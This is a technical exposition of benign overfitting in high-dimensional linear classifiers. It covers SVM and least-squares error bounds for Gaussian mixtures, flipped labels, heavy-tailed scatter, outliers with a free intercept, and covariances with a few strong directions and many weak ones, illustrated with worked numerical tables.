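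If μ is an eigenvector of Σ, the proof's estimates give more than the theorem states. When μ is fixed and n and p grow so that tr(Σ) stays far above the required size and ‖Σ‖_F²/n tends to zero, the SVM approaches the direction of μ closely enough for its error to tend to the Bayes risk, Φ(−‖μ‖²/‖μ‖_Σ). The overfitting is then benign even though the Bayes risk stays positive. The theorem cannot show this because its bound has an unspecified constant in the exponent. Such benign overfitting cannot happen for Σ = I under these assumptions, since ‖Σ‖_F²/n = p/n is then at least Cn.

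### Eigenvalues that decay like a power

To see what a decaying spectrum does, Cao and colleagues set λ_k = k^(−α) with 0 ≤ α < 1. The total variance tr(Σ) grows like p^(1−α), so it increases without limit for every such α. The sum of squares ‖Σ‖_F² grows like p^(1−2α) if α < 1/2 and like log p if α = 1/2, and it stays bounded if α > 1/2. With n a large constant and p large enough, the error tends to zero if ‖μ‖ grows faster than

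- p^(1/4−α/2) for α < 1/2,
- (log p)^(1/4) for α = 1/2,
- any constant for 1/2 < α < 1.

For α above 1/2, a fixed ‖μ‖ of order √(log(1/ε)) keeps the error below ε however large p becomes. But the faster the decay, the more dimensions the theorem requires. The table sets the unknown constants to 1 and omits the condition involving μ.

| α | ‖Σ‖_F² at p = 1,000,000 | Smallest p that meets the conditions on tr(Σ), n = 100 |
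|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | about 2,000 | about 11,000 |
| 0.5 | about 14 | about 250,000 |
| 0.75 | about 2.6 | about 4 billion |

Minsker and colleagues extended to this mixture the weaker requirement that r(Σ) be of order n log n. That requirement would reduce the last entry to about 180 million. For α above 1, the total variance is bounded, so no number of dimensions is enough once n is large.

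These spectra also give a case in which knowing Σ does not help. Linear discriminant analysis uses the direction Σ⁻¹w̄, which rescales every direction to equal variance. In high dimension this gives the estimation noise in the many weak directions as much influence as the noise in the strong ones. Minsker and colleagues prove that its expected error is at least

C exp( −cm²/(m + p/n) ), with m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

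If μ lies along the first eigenvector, m equals ‖μ‖² and discriminant analysis needs ‖μ‖ to grow like p^(1/4) for every α. For α = 0.75, the plain average and the SVM need only a mean of constant length.

The bound also depends on the direction of μ. If μ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k, then ‖μ‖_Σ² = λ_k‖μ‖², so the classes are easiest to separate when they vary least along the line that joins their centres. The direction affects the error noticeably only when the signal is strong, because the estimation term ‖Σ‖_F²/n does not depend on it.

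In simulations with n = 10, Cao and colleagues found that a larger p raises the error at α = 0.2, while at α = 0.8 the curves for different p nearly coincide, as the theory predicts. But they computed the least-squares formula in every run. For α = 0.8 and p = 2,000, the dimension they used in their other experiments, tr(Σ) is about 18, less than n√n ≈ 32, so the theorem does not guarantee that the SVM gives the same curves.

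Those other experiments, which track how fast the error falls as ‖μ‖ grows, are harder to interpret. −log R(w) should grow like ‖μ‖⁴ when ‖Σ‖_F² dominates and like ‖μ‖² when the scatter along μ dominates. With n = 10, Cao and colleagues report growth like ‖μ‖² for α up to 0.4 and faster growth for α = 0.6 and 0.8, the reverse of what they expected from their bound. Part of the reason may be that they drew μ in a random direction. At α = 0.8 this makes ‖μ‖_Σ² only about 0.009‖μ‖², so the scatter along μ contributes little and the bound predicts faster growth.

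### Wang and Thrampoulidis on Gaussian mixtures

Wang and Thrampoulidis studied the same mixture with Gaussian noise at about the same time. Their bounds cover all ridge solutions w_τ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹y, where τ = 0 gives the minimum-norm interpolator and τ → ∞ gives the direction of the average of yᵢxᵢ. Wang and Thrampoulidis measure difficulty by the signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖⁴/‖μ‖_Σ², which equals ‖μ‖² when Σ = I.

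For general Σ without a dominant direction, their denominator contains ‖Σ‖_F² where Cao and colleagues have ‖Σ‖_F²/n, so their bound is weaker by up to a factor of n in the exponent. For Σ = I, they recover this factor and find the same two regimes, separated at ‖μ‖² = p/n. They also need fewer dimensions. Their error bound for least squares holds once p exceeds a constant times n, and it carries over to the SVM if p exceeds both about 10n log n and a constant times n√(log n)·‖μ‖, whereas Cao and colleagues require p ≥ Cn².

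Their simulations with n = 100 and fixed ‖μ‖ show that the error first falls and then rises as p grows beyond n. For Σ = I the proof formulas reproduce this. With s ≈ n/(p − n), t ≈ (n/p)‖μ‖² and h ≈ 0, they give

(μ·w)²/‖w‖² ≈ ‖μ‖⁴(1 − n/p) / (p/n + ‖μ‖²),

which is largest at p = n(1 + √(1 + ‖μ‖²)). For n = 100 and ‖μ‖² = 10, the error of the minimum-norm interpolator is about 4.4% at p = 150, 1.0% at p = 430 and 17% at p = 10,000. The Bayes risk is 0.08% throughout.

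When no eigenvalue dominates, their bound improves steadily as the ridge penalty τ grows, so it is best for the plain average. But Tsigler and colleagues proved that, with correct labels, a larger penalty brings no significant improvement once the weak directions have a high effective rank.

More regularisation can increase the error, however, when one eigenvalue, λ₁, is much larger than the rest and μ lies in another direction. The average then has a large random component in the direction of λ₁. Interpolation multiplies this component by about S/(S + nλ₁), where S is the sum of the other eigenvalues. A ridge penalty τ adds to S, so the component shrinks less.

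Wang and Thrampoulidis ran an experiment with n = 30 in which one direction had ten times the combined variance of all the others. The other directions each had variance 50, and the mean had length 25 and lay along one of them. Some regularisation reduced the error at p = 75 and p = 100. For larger p the error rose with the regularisation parameter τ, so interpolation was best. At p = 500 the approximations above give an error of about 2% for the interpolator and 49% for the plain average.

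*Flipped labels.* For Σ = I, Wang and Thrampoulidis also allow each label to flip independently with a small probability η. If

p ≥ C max( n log n, n√(log n)·‖μ‖, n‖μ‖² )

and ‖μ‖ exceeds a constant, the SVM interpolates the recorded labels, and with high probability

R(w) ≤ η + exp( −cn‖μ‖⁴/p ).

This is the bound that Chatterji and Long's proof gives once the lost factor n is restored, but here p only needs to be of order n log n when the signal is weak. The result with flipped labels covers only the weak-signal regime because it requires p ≥ Cn‖μ‖². With correct labels and n fixed, the error vanishes as p grows if ‖μ‖ = p^β for any β between 1/4 and 1. With flipped labels, Wang and Thrampoulidis guarantee that the error converges to η only for β up to 1/2.

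## Wrong labels when the two classes are far apart

Moving the two classes apart makes classification easier when the labels are correct, but flipped labels complicate this. A flipped training point lies near the centre of one class but carries the label of the other, so an interpolating classifier has to put it on the same side of the decision boundary as the distant class. The bounds so far do not cover this situation, because both Chatterji and Long and Wang and Thrampoulidis require p ≥ Cn‖μ‖² when labels are wrong.

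Beyond that range the plain average no longer interpolates. As the worked example showed, it fits flipped points only while ‖μ‖² is below p/(n(1 − 2η)), which is 1,250 for n = 100, p = 100,000 and η = 0.1. At ‖μ‖² = 10,000 the average scores the ten flipped points at about −7, so it gives them all their true labels. It is an excellent classifier, but fitting the recorded labels requires a different w.

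### The best compromise between right and wrong labels

We can find that w by hand if the scatter vectors are exactly perpendicular to one another and to μ, each with squared length p. Let v = μ·w. The shared direction then adds v to the signed score of every correctly labelled point and −v to that of every flipped point. To reach a score of 1, a correct point needs 1 − v from its own scatter direction and a flipped point needs 1 + v. The squared length of w is therefore

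‖w‖² = v²/‖μ‖² + (n/p)·[ (1 − η)(1 − v)² + η(1 + v)² ],

and it is smallest at

v = (1 − 2η)·n‖μ‖²/(n‖μ‖² + p).

However far apart the classes are, v never exceeds 1 − 2η, the average recorded label among points whose true label is +1. A larger v would save effort on the correct points but cost more on the flipped ones. Dividing by v² gives

(‖w‖/μ·w)² = [ 4η(1 − η)n/p + (1 + 4η(1 − η))/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴) ] / (1 − 2η)².

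For Gaussian scatter, the clean error is Φ(−μ·w/‖w‖), so a smaller value means a lower error. A stronger signal shrinks the last two terms but not the first, which comes from fitting wrong labels. Without flipped labels, the first term is zero and μ·w/‖w‖ grows like ‖μ‖ without limit.

The flipped points also gain influence as the classes move farther apart. In the example with ten flipped labels out of 100, the flipped points carry about 11% of the total weight at ‖μ‖² = 100, 41% at 10,000 and 50% at 1,000,000.

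### A bound for heavy tails and unequal lengths

Hashimoto and colleagues proved that this formula holds up to constants for much more general data. Their scatter is

z = gWξ, with WWᵀ = Σ.

The vector ξ has independent coordinates with mean zero and variance one, and these coordinates need only slightly more than two finite moments. The random factor g > 0 multiplies the whole vector, so some examples can be much longer than others. The factor g has mean square 1, and both g and 1/g must satisfy moment conditions.

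Their proof separates geometry from probability. The geometric part works for any training set with these properties:

- The scatter vectors, rescaled to length one, are nearly perpendicular to one another and to μ.
- No scatter vector is longer than some limit M.
- The average of 1/‖z_i‖² over the training set is close to its expected value, which we write as 1/T.
- The same average, with a minus sign for flipped examples, is close to (1 − 2η)/T.

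The probabilistic part shows that training sets from the model usually have these properties when tr(Σ) is large enough.

The quantity T replaces p. It is a kind of average squared length, but one in which short vectors count most, because adding one unit to a point's score along its own scatter direction adds 1/‖z_i‖² to ‖w‖². In this model T = tr(Σ)/E[g⁻²], which is simply p when Σ = I and g = 1. Under conditions on n, tr(Σ) and ‖μ‖, the SVM fits every recorded label with probability at least 1 − 5δ, and

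R(w) ≤ η + (c‖Σ‖/(1 − 2η)²) · ( ηn/T + 1/‖μ‖² + T/(n‖μ‖⁴) ).

The table gives the values of the terms for Σ = I and g = 1, with n = 100, p = 100,000 and η = 0.1. The last two rows use the formula for perpendicular scatter.

| | ‖μ‖² = 100 | ‖μ‖² = 10,000 | ‖μ‖² = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ηn/p | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1/‖μ‖² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| p/(n‖μ‖⁴) | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.000000001 |
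| Sum | 0.11 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Sum with correct labels | 0.11 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| μ·w/‖w‖, 10% flipped | 2.4 | 36 | 42 |
| μ·w/‖w‖, correct labels | 3.0 | 95 | 1,000 |

With correct labels, the behaviour changes only once, at ‖μ‖² ≈ p/n, as in the bound of Cao and colleagues. With flipped labels and small η, it changes again near ‖μ‖² = p/(ηn), which is 10,000 here. Beyond that point a stronger signal hardly helps, and only more dimensions per example lower the error floor.

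For Gaussian scatter the floor has no practical effect at these sizes, because points 36 standard deviations from the mean are too rare to matter. The floor becomes visible when the scatter has heavy tails, as in a multivariate t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to unit variance, for which T = p/3. With wrong labels, the formula for perpendicular scatter, with p replaced by T, gives a clean error of about 1 in 57,000 at ‖μ‖² = 10,000 and 1 in 68,000 at ‖μ‖² = 1,000,000. With correct labels, the error falls over the same range from about 1 in 4.5 million to less than 1 in 4 billion.

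Unequal lengths also give interpolation an advantage over the plain average. The interpolator weights each example roughly in inverse proportion to ‖z_i‖², while the plain average gives long, noisy vectors the same weight as short ones. For weak signals and the t distribution above, the interpolator's squared ratio (μ·w)²/‖w‖² is about three times the average's.

The error bound itself falls only polynomially because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which needs nothing beyond a finite variance. For sub-Gaussian scatter Hashimoto and colleagues also give an exponential version. With Σ = I and g = 1 it is

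R(w) ≤ η + (1 − η)·exp( −c(1 − 2η)² / (n/p + p/(n‖μ‖⁴)) ).

It requires p to be at least of order n²/η² but places no upper limit on ‖μ‖. With n fixed and ‖μ‖ = p^β, the error converges to η as p grows for every β above 1/4, whereas Wang and Thrampoulidis proved this only for β up to 1/2. Heavier tails require a larger p. For g = 1, the sufficient condition on p is of order n³ if the coordinates have four finite moments and n^6.5 if they have 2.5.

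### Why few wrong labels need more dimensions

Counterintuitively, the requirement on p grows as η shrinks, because the proof relies on every example being a support vector. When the signal is strong, v is close to 1 − 2η, and a correctly labelled point needs only about 2η from its own scatter direction. If η is small, a little interference from other examples is enough to supply that amount, and the point is no longer a support vector.

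The theorem's constants make its conditions very strict. For η = 0.1, the fraction of flipped labels in the sample must be so close to 10% that n has to be at least about 2,300. The near-orthogonality condition then requires more than eight billion dimensions, and ‖μ‖ must be at least about 220. No column in the table meets all these conditions, so the theorem supports how the figures scale but not the individual figures.

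In slightly later work, Tsigler and colleagues bounded the same ratio for the minimum-norm interpolator. For Σ = I and fixed η, the two results agree up to constants. As η tends to zero, their floor shrinks only like 1/ln²(1/η), rather than in proportion to η, so at η = 0.001 it is about 26 times as large, ignoring unknown constants. Their result allows a few directions of much larger variance, which Hashimoto and colleagues exclude, but it does not establish when the interpolator is the SVM.

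### When overfitting is benign and when it is not

An upper bound cannot show that the floor is real. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore also proved lower bounds. One covers scatter whose length is independent of its direction, where the direction has a probability density bounded above and below by constants relative to the uniform distribution on the sphere. The error above η is then, up to those constants,

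½(1 − 2η) · P( ‖z‖·|u₁| > 1/ζ ),

where u₁ is the first coordinate of a random unit vector and ζ² is of the same order as the three-term sum divided by (1 − 2η)². The floor therefore belongs to the problem and does not come from a loose proof.

The other lower bound assumes Gaussian coordinates ξ and lets g be heavy-tailed. Suppose η is fixed, the eigenvalues of Σ stay between two positive constants, and p grows faster than n², or faster than n^(2+2/ℓ) if g has only ℓ finite moments. Then the SVM's error tends to η if and only if

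‖μ‖ grows faster than (p/n)^(1/4).

The threshold for how fast the signal must grow does not depend on the flip rate η, as long as η is fixed below one half. Random flips only enlarge the constants and create the floor, which vanishes because n/p tends to zero.

At the threshold, with ‖μ‖ = (p/n)^(1/4), Σ = I, g = 1 and η = 0.1, the ratio μ·w/‖w‖ tends to 0.8. The SVM's error rate then tends to 21% on true labels and 27% on recorded labels. The Bayes risk on recorded labels tends to 10%, because ‖μ‖ still grows without limit and a rule that knew μ would almost always predict the true label.

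The theory is incomplete when labels are flipped, the signal is strong and p is below order n². Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this case with p = n^1.2 and ten repetitions per setting. The error approached the noise rate when ‖μ‖ = n^0.2 but not at the threshold ‖μ‖ = n^0.05. At the stronger signal, the error fell faster without label noise, as the bounds predict. These results suggest that the n² requirement comes from the proof.

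Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated t-distributed coordinates with p = n^1.8 and ‖μ‖ = n^0.3. The error fell towards η when the coordinates had 2.1 or more finite moments and stayed high at 1.9 and below. They take this as a sign that finite variance is necessary for benign overfitting. But they tested only one growth rate for ‖μ‖, and with correct labels, a strong enough signal overcomes any scatter. Infinite variance may therefore raise the signal strength needed for benign overfitting without making it impossible.

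### Two spheres and one plane

The result with flipped labels looks even less likely geometrically. If we multiply each input by its recorded label, the correctly labelled points lie near a sphere of radius √p around μ, and the flipped ones lie near a sphere of the same radius around −μ. The plane on which all signed scores equal 1 has to pass through both spheres.

As the spheres move apart, this plane eventually becomes nearly parallel to the line joining their centres. In the example, the angle between w and μ is about 76 degrees at ‖μ‖² = 100, falls to a minimum of 60 degrees near ‖μ‖² = 1,700, and reaches 88 degrees at ‖μ‖² = 1,000,000. There the decision boundary passes only 42 units from the centre of a sphere with radius 316, so it would seem to cut off nearly half the sphere.

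In high dimension it cuts off almost nothing. Hashimoto and colleagues invoke the *blow-up lemma*, which states that if a set covers at least half of a sphere of radius √p, then the points within distance d of it cover a fraction of at least

1 − 2·exp(−cd²),

whatever the dimension. Nearly all of the sphere's area lies within a few units of any equator. The boundary only needs to be a moderate number of units from the centre, even though the radius is in the hundreds.

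The same picture gives the weights in the compromise. The point w/‖w‖² is the point of the plane closest to the origin, and it is a weighted average of two points:

- the closest point on the plane through the correctly labelled examples, which is μ plus a little scatter;
- the closest point on the plane through the flipped examples, which is −μ plus more scatter, because there are fewer examples to average.

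When the signal is weak, the weights on μ and −μ are 1 − η and η. As the signal grows stronger, both weights tend to one half, so the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a small multiple of μ that is still enough for accurate classification.

### Where the SVM and least squares part ways

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, under their conditions for flipped labels, the SVM equals the least-squares solution however large ‖μ‖ is. With correct labels the equality can fail. In the last column of the table without flips, the average held-out score is 0.999 with a standard deviation of about 0.001, so roughly one score in six exceeds 1 and not all examples can be support vectors. With 10% flipped labels, the held-out scores are near 0.8 for correctly labeled points and −0.8 for flipped ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and every example is a support vector.

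Hashimoto and colleagues give an extreme case in which the scatter is ±μ/‖μ‖, so all inputs lie on one line. The SVM depends only on the points nearest the origin, while least squares averages over all of them. Their weight vectors have different lengths but the same direction, so they make the same predictions. For very strong signals and correct labels, Hashimoto and colleagues use the geometric bound from the previous section instead of least squares.

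### Adding an intercept

These results are for boundaries through the origin. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) extends them to inputs with an appended constant 1. The shared coordinate adds the same amount to every inner product, which makes the inputs less nearly orthogonal. The extension therefore needs an extra condition on tr(Σ), of order n² in the mildest case and n²/η with flipped labels.

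For Σ = I, the original requirements already imply the extra condition, so the threshold (p/n)^(1/4) does not change. For other covariances, the extra condition can be the strictest requirement. It depends on the units of the data, since multiplying every input by 10 multiplies tr(Σ) by 100 but leaves the appended constant at 1. Kondo notes that the condition may be an artefact of the proof.

### Outliers and a free intercept

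The usual SVM does not penalise its intercept, which makes it vulnerable to a different kind of bad example. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) holds the number of examples fixed while p grows. The origin is midway between the classes, so their means are ±μ. One class also contains m outliers, whose means are offset in directions nearly perpendicular to μ and to one another.

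If D_k is the expected squared distance of outlier k from the midpoint, all the outliers act through a single number,

κ = 1/(1/D_1 + … + 1/D_m).

So m outliers at the same distance have the same effect as one outlier with 1/m of the squared distance. This can lead to two separate failures.

When κ < ‖μ‖², the contaminated class loses its genuine support vectors, and the SVM represents that class by its outliers alone. For p = 20,000, ten genuine examples per class, ‖μ‖² = 2,500 and D_k = 20,000, Nakayama's theory predicts this loss above eight outliers. In simulations with these settings, the total weight on the class's genuine examples (in units of 1/p) fell from 2.4 with one outlier to 0.04 with eight and zero with ten.

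The SVM can also misclassify the *other* class, which contains no outliers. An outlier near the midpoint gets almost no score from w, yet its signed score must be at least 1. The cheapest solution is to raise the intercept, which moves the boundary towards the clean class. If both classes have the same covariance and size, let τ = tr(Σ)/n₁, where n₁ is the number of genuine examples per class. The clean class is lost when κ falls below

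τ²/(4‖μ‖²) if τ ≥ 2‖μ‖², or τ − ‖μ‖² if ‖μ‖² < τ < 2‖μ‖².

With p = 20,000, τ = 2,000 and ‖μ‖² = 750, the threshold is about 1,330. A single outlier produced these average errors over ten simulated training sets:

| κ | Error on the clean class | Error on the contaminated class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 95% | 0% |
| 1,330 | 51% | 0% |
| 1,750 | 2% | 0% |

The transition is sharp, but a single outlier causes it only if it is unusually close to the midpoint. A genuine example in this simulation has a squared distance of about 20,750 from the midpoint, nearly 16 times the threshold. If the outliers were as scattered as the genuine examples, it would take at least 15 of them to cause the transition, in a class with only ten genuine examples.

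Outliers in the two classes pull the intercept in opposite directions, and Nakayama proves that at most one class can fail. If the contamination is symmetric, new points have the same limiting scores as they would without outliers. The margin still shrinks, so it is again a poor guide to the error. In the most contaminated simulation, it shrank by a factor of about 4.2, but the SVM made no errors.

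Flipped labels are not outliers of this kind unless the signal is weak compared with the scatter, because Nakayama's assumptions require offsets perpendicular to μ and a flipped point is offset along it. The failure also depends on the intercept being unpenalised. Logistic regression with an appended constant minimises ‖w‖² + b² in the limit, which penalises a large intercept. In the simulation with κ = 210, the shortest solution with b = 0 has ‖w‖² of about 0.005, so |b| cannot exceed about 0.07. Genuine points score about ±0.43, so the classifier would still separate the classes. Dividing all inputs by √p would remove this protection, because w would become much longer and a large intercept would add relatively little to ‖w‖² + b².

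For the SVM with a free intercept, Nakayama suggests correcting the intercept or capping each example's weight, as a soft-margin SVM does. The diagonal entries of the centred Gram matrix estimate each example's squared distance from the midpoint, so a practitioner can find unusually close examples before training.

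## Data with a few strong directions and many weak ones

The bounds above mostly need training points that are nearly perpendicular, which excludes data where a few directions carry much of the variance. A weaker condition allows such directions. It asks for k strong directions, with k much smaller than n, and a long tail of weak ones whose effective rank is large compared with n. With λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … for the eigenvalues of Σ and Λ = Σ_{i>k} λ_i for the total variance of the tail (a number here, not a matrix), the condition is

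Λ ≥ C( nλ_{k+1} + √(n Σ_{i>k} λ_i²) ).

Up to constants, this means that r_k(Σ) and R_k(Σ) are both large multiples of n. Each input consists of a strong part s, with k coordinates, and a weak part t. If the coordinates are also independent and sub-Gaussian, the n × n matrix of inner products between the weak parts is close to Λ·I.

For example, suppose n = 1,000 and the data has two strong directions with variances 100 and 1, plus a million weak directions with variance 0.0001 each. Then Λ = 100, and r_2 and R_2 are both a million. But the effective rank of the whole covariance, r(Σ), is only about 2, so the earlier theorems that require it to be high don't apply.

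### What the tail does in linear regression

In regression the labels are y = θ·x + noise, and the question is how much harm the minimum-norm interpolator does by fitting the noise. Let S and T be the matrices whose rows are the strong and weak parts of the inputs. Since TTᵀ is close to Λ·I, the interpolator's weights on the strong directions are

Sᵀ(SSᵀ + TTᵀ)⁻¹y ≈ Sᵀ(SSᵀ + ΛI)⁻¹y.

The right-hand side is the formula for ridge regression on the strong directions alone, with penalty Λ. The tail therefore acts as a built-in ridge penalty.

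The error from fitting the noise, k/n + n/R_k(Σ) in units of the noise variance σ², has two sources. In the strong directions, the noise vector ε has n entries but can influence only k weights, so a fraction k/n of its energy affects these weights. The tail fits the rest of the noise with weights of about Tᵀε/Λ, which produce an error of variance nσ²Σ_{i>k}λ_i²/Λ² = σ²n/R_k on a fresh input. In the example, the two terms are 0.002 and 0.001, so fitting the noise perfectly adds about 0.3% of the noise variance to the error.

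Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, so a tail of high effective rank is necessary as well as sufficient. Their upper bound also includes a signal term, which is small when the total variance tr(Σ) is far below n times the largest eigenvalue. Limiting the effect of noise on predictions takes many weak directions, but learning the signal requires that their total variance stay small.

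For one fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, few spectra satisfy both conditions. If λ_i = i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. Faster decay leaves too few weak directions to spread the noise over, and slower decay makes the total variance infinite. Many more spectra work in finite dimension when p can grow with n. The eigenvalues may even fall exponentially if each of the p directions also gets the same small amount of extra variance. Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the extra variance, summed over all directions, is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

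### The same structure in a two-class mixture

Tsigler and colleagues studied the least-squares classifier for the mixture x = ỹμ + z under this condition. Their derivation for correct labels is geometric. Multiply each input by its label to get the points μ + y_i z_i. As in the previous section, w points from the origin to the closest point of the flat plane through them. If μ is zero, call this closest point a. With Z for the matrix of scatter vectors and A = ZZᵀ, it is

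a = ZᵀA⁻¹y / (yᵀA⁻¹y).

Now shift all the points by μ, and split μ into three perpendicular parts:

- The part parallel to the plane slides the plane along itself and changes nothing.
- The part along a moves the plane towards the origin or away from it, which only rescales a.
- The part perpendicular to every scatter vector, μ_⊥, adds directly to the closest point.

The new closest point is (1 + h)a + μ_⊥, where h is a random number with mean zero.

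How much of μ survives in μ_⊥ depends on the direction. Take a direction of variance λ_i, and let g be the list of the n training points' coordinates along it. Treating all the other directions as contributing Λ·I, the fraction of this direction that lies outside the span of the scatter vectors is

1 − gᵀ(ggᵀ + ΛI)⁻¹g = 1/(1 + ‖g‖²/Λ) ≈ (Λ/n)/(λ_i + Λ/n).

With yᵀA⁻¹y ≈ n/Λ, the classifier then behaves like

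ZᵀA⁻¹y + (Σ + (Λ/n)I)⁻¹μ.

The first term is noise unrelated to μ. The second is a ridge-regularised version of Σ⁻¹μ, the optimal direction for Gaussian scatter. Where λ_i is much larger than Λ/n, the component of μ is divided by about λ_i, as in the optimal rule. Tsigler and colleagues call this "recovering the geometry". Where λ_i is much smaller than Λ/n, every component is multiplied by about n/Λ, so the classifier is nearly proportional to μ in those directions. In effect, least squares does discriminant analysis in the strong directions and plain averaging in the weak ones, where full discriminant analysis adds too much noise.

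Suppose in the example that μ has coordinate 3 in each of the two strong directions and zero elsewhere. The optimal weights on these directions are 0.03 and 3, and least squares gives about 0.03 and 2.7. Both rules mispredict about 0.13% of true labels. The plain average mispredicts about 28% because it weights the two directions equally, which lets the direction with variance 100 dominate the other.

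### How the error changes as the classes move apart

For Gaussian scatter the clean error depends only on the ratio μ·w/‖w‖_Σ, where ‖w‖_Σ is √(wᵀΣw). Tsigler and colleagues bound this ratio with three quantities. Up to constants, these are

- N = μᵀ(Σ + (Λ/n)I)⁻¹μ, which grows like ‖μ‖²;
- D = ‖(Σ + (Λ/n)I)⁻¹μ‖_Σ, which grows like ‖μ‖;
- V = k/n + n/R_k(Σ), the noise cost from regression, which does not depend on μ.

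If the flip rate η is below a small constant and N is a large multiple of D/√n, then with high probability

μ·w/‖w‖_Σ ≥ c·N / ( √V·(1 + σN) + D ),

where σ depends only on η and is zero when all labels are correct. The bound passes through several regimes as μ grows in a fixed direction:

- While N is below about D/√n, random terms dominate μ·w. With correct labels, w points away from μ with at least a constant probability.
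- Next, the signal dominates μ·w but the noise term still dominates ‖w‖_Σ. The ratio is about N/√V and grows like ‖μ‖².
- Once D exceeds √V, the classifier is effectively (Σ + (Λ/n)I)⁻¹μ, and the ratio is about N/D, which grows like ‖μ‖.
- With flipped labels there is a last regime, in which the bound stops growing at about 1/(σ√V). Depending on the direction of μ, the bound may skip the regime before it.

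The last regime comes from the way the interpolator fits wrong labels. Let u = y − ξỹ be what remains of the recorded labels after removing a multiple of the true ones, with ξ ≈ 1 − 2η. The minimum-norm interpolator is

w = ZᵀA⁻¹u + ( ξ − μ·ZᵀA⁻¹u )·w_clean,

where w_clean is the interpolator for the true labels. The first term fits u along the scatter vectors, but its inner product with μ shifts every score by a multiple of the true label. The second term corrects the shift and adds the missing ξỹ. The two terms are perpendicular, so their sum is the shortest solution.

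When μ is very long, the random number μ·ZᵀA⁻¹u can exceed ξ, and then w contains a negative multiple of the clean classifier w_clean. The predictions of w can still be accurate. Because μ·w_clean is close to 1, the two random contributions to μ·w nearly cancel, and μ·w stays near ξ. Meanwhile ‖w_clean‖_Σ shrinks towards zero, which leaves only ‖ZᵀA⁻¹u‖_Σ in the denominator. This norm is the error of an interpolator in regression with noise vector u, and its square is about V up to a constant factor. For well-separated classes the ratio is therefore large when k/n and n/R_k are both small, which is also the condition under which interpolating noise adds little error in regression.

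The resemblance is limited to the noise. In regression, the interpolator learns none of the signal in the tail, but in the mixture it can classify very well even if μ lies entirely in the tail, because every input contains a copy of μ.

To see the regimes in numbers, replace the random quantities by their typical values. The formulas above then give

(‖w‖_Σ/μ·w)² ≈ (V + D²)/N² + 4η(1 − η)/(1 − 2η)² · V(1 + 1/N)²,

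which reduces to the formula of the previous section when Σ = I. The table applies it to the example, with μ equal to a in both strong directions. The entries are values of μ·w/‖w‖_Σ.

| | a = 0.3 | a = 3 | a = 30 | a = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.30 | 3.0 | 30 | 301 |
| Plain average, correct labels | 0.04 | 0.59 | 6.0 | 60 |
| Least squares, correct labels | 0.30 | 3.0 | 30 | 301 |
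| Least squares, 10% flipped | 0.29 | 3.0 | 19 | 25 |

Here, the first two regimes end before a reaches 0.06, so with correct labels the ratio grows linearly throughout the table. With flipped labels, the ratio levels off at 25.

### When more ridge regularisation helps, does nothing or harms

An explicit ridge penalty τ adds to the built-in one, so every formula holds with Λ + τ in place of Λ. A larger penalty brings little improvement when the labels are correct and the tail has a high effective rank. More precisely, Tsigler and colleagues prove that if the ratio is α at one penalty, it is at most a constant times 1 + α at any larger one, with both ratios taken at the same fixed quantile over training sets. The bound holds because N/D never increases with the penalty.

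If μ lies along a single strong eigenvector, or entirely in the tail, and is long enough for D to exceed √V, then increasing the penalty changes N/D by at most a constant factor.

The penalty does harm in two situations. One is that it destroys the recovered geometry. A very large penalty turns least squares into the plain average, and for a μ confined to the strong directions the ratio can then fall by a factor of up to

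(λ₁ + λ_k)/(2√(λ₁λ_k)).

The worst case is a μ with equal components along the strongest and weakest of the strong directions. The example uses such a μ, and its factor is about 5 (first two rows of the table).

A penalty can also do harm when μ has one part in a strong direction and another in the tail. Suppose that the only strong direction has variance 1, the tail is as before, and μ has length 1 in each. The strong direction then supplies nearly all the noise in the score, and the tail supplies most of the useful signal. Interpolation shrinks the strong component of μ to about a tenth the size of the tail component, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12. A penalty of τ = 900 raises Λ + τ to 1,000, weakens this shrinkage, and lowers the ratio to about 3. Tsigler and colleagues construct examples in which the best penalty is negative because the tail already regularises too much.

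A penalty can help when labels are flipped, because V falls as τ grows. At a = 30 in the table, setting τ = 900 raises the ratio from 19 to about 23. Tsigler and colleagues expect a real benefit only in the last regime and leave a careful study to future work.

### Two gaps in the least-squares results

The first gap is that a bound for least squares applies directly to the SVM only if every example is a support vector, and strong directions tend to prevent that. With a = 3 and correct labels, a held-out score in the example has mean 0.89 and standard deviation 0.30. About 36% of the scores exceed 1, so the least-squares and SVM classifiers differ.

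The second gap is that Tsigler and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the ratio when labels are flipped. This gives an upper bound on the error but does not show that the error is ever that large. With correct labels, they prove upper and lower bounds on the ratio that agree up to a constant, at a fixed quantile over training sets. They believe the flipped-label bound is tight when η is a constant, but that its dependence on η is too pessimistic when η is small. They also suspect that benign overfitting in classification requires a tail of high effective rank, as it does in regression, but do not prove it.

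### What the SVM minimises on the strong directions

Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, closed part of the first gap by analysing the maximum-margin classifier directly. The strong part s has a fixed number k of dimensions and may have almost any joint distribution with the label y. The only structural assumption is that the weak parts of different training examples are nearly perpendicular.

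The argument is short when they are exactly perpendicular. Fix the weights v on the strong directions. Example i needs a signed score of at least 1, and the strong part supplies y_i(s_i·v). The weak part must supply whatever is missing, max(0, 1 − y_i(s_i·v)). Because the weak parts are perpendicular, each example can do this along its own t_i, at a cost in squared length of the missing amount squared divided by ‖t_i‖². The SVM minimises the total squared length, so v minimises

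(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(s_i·v))² / ‖t_i‖² + ‖v‖²/n.

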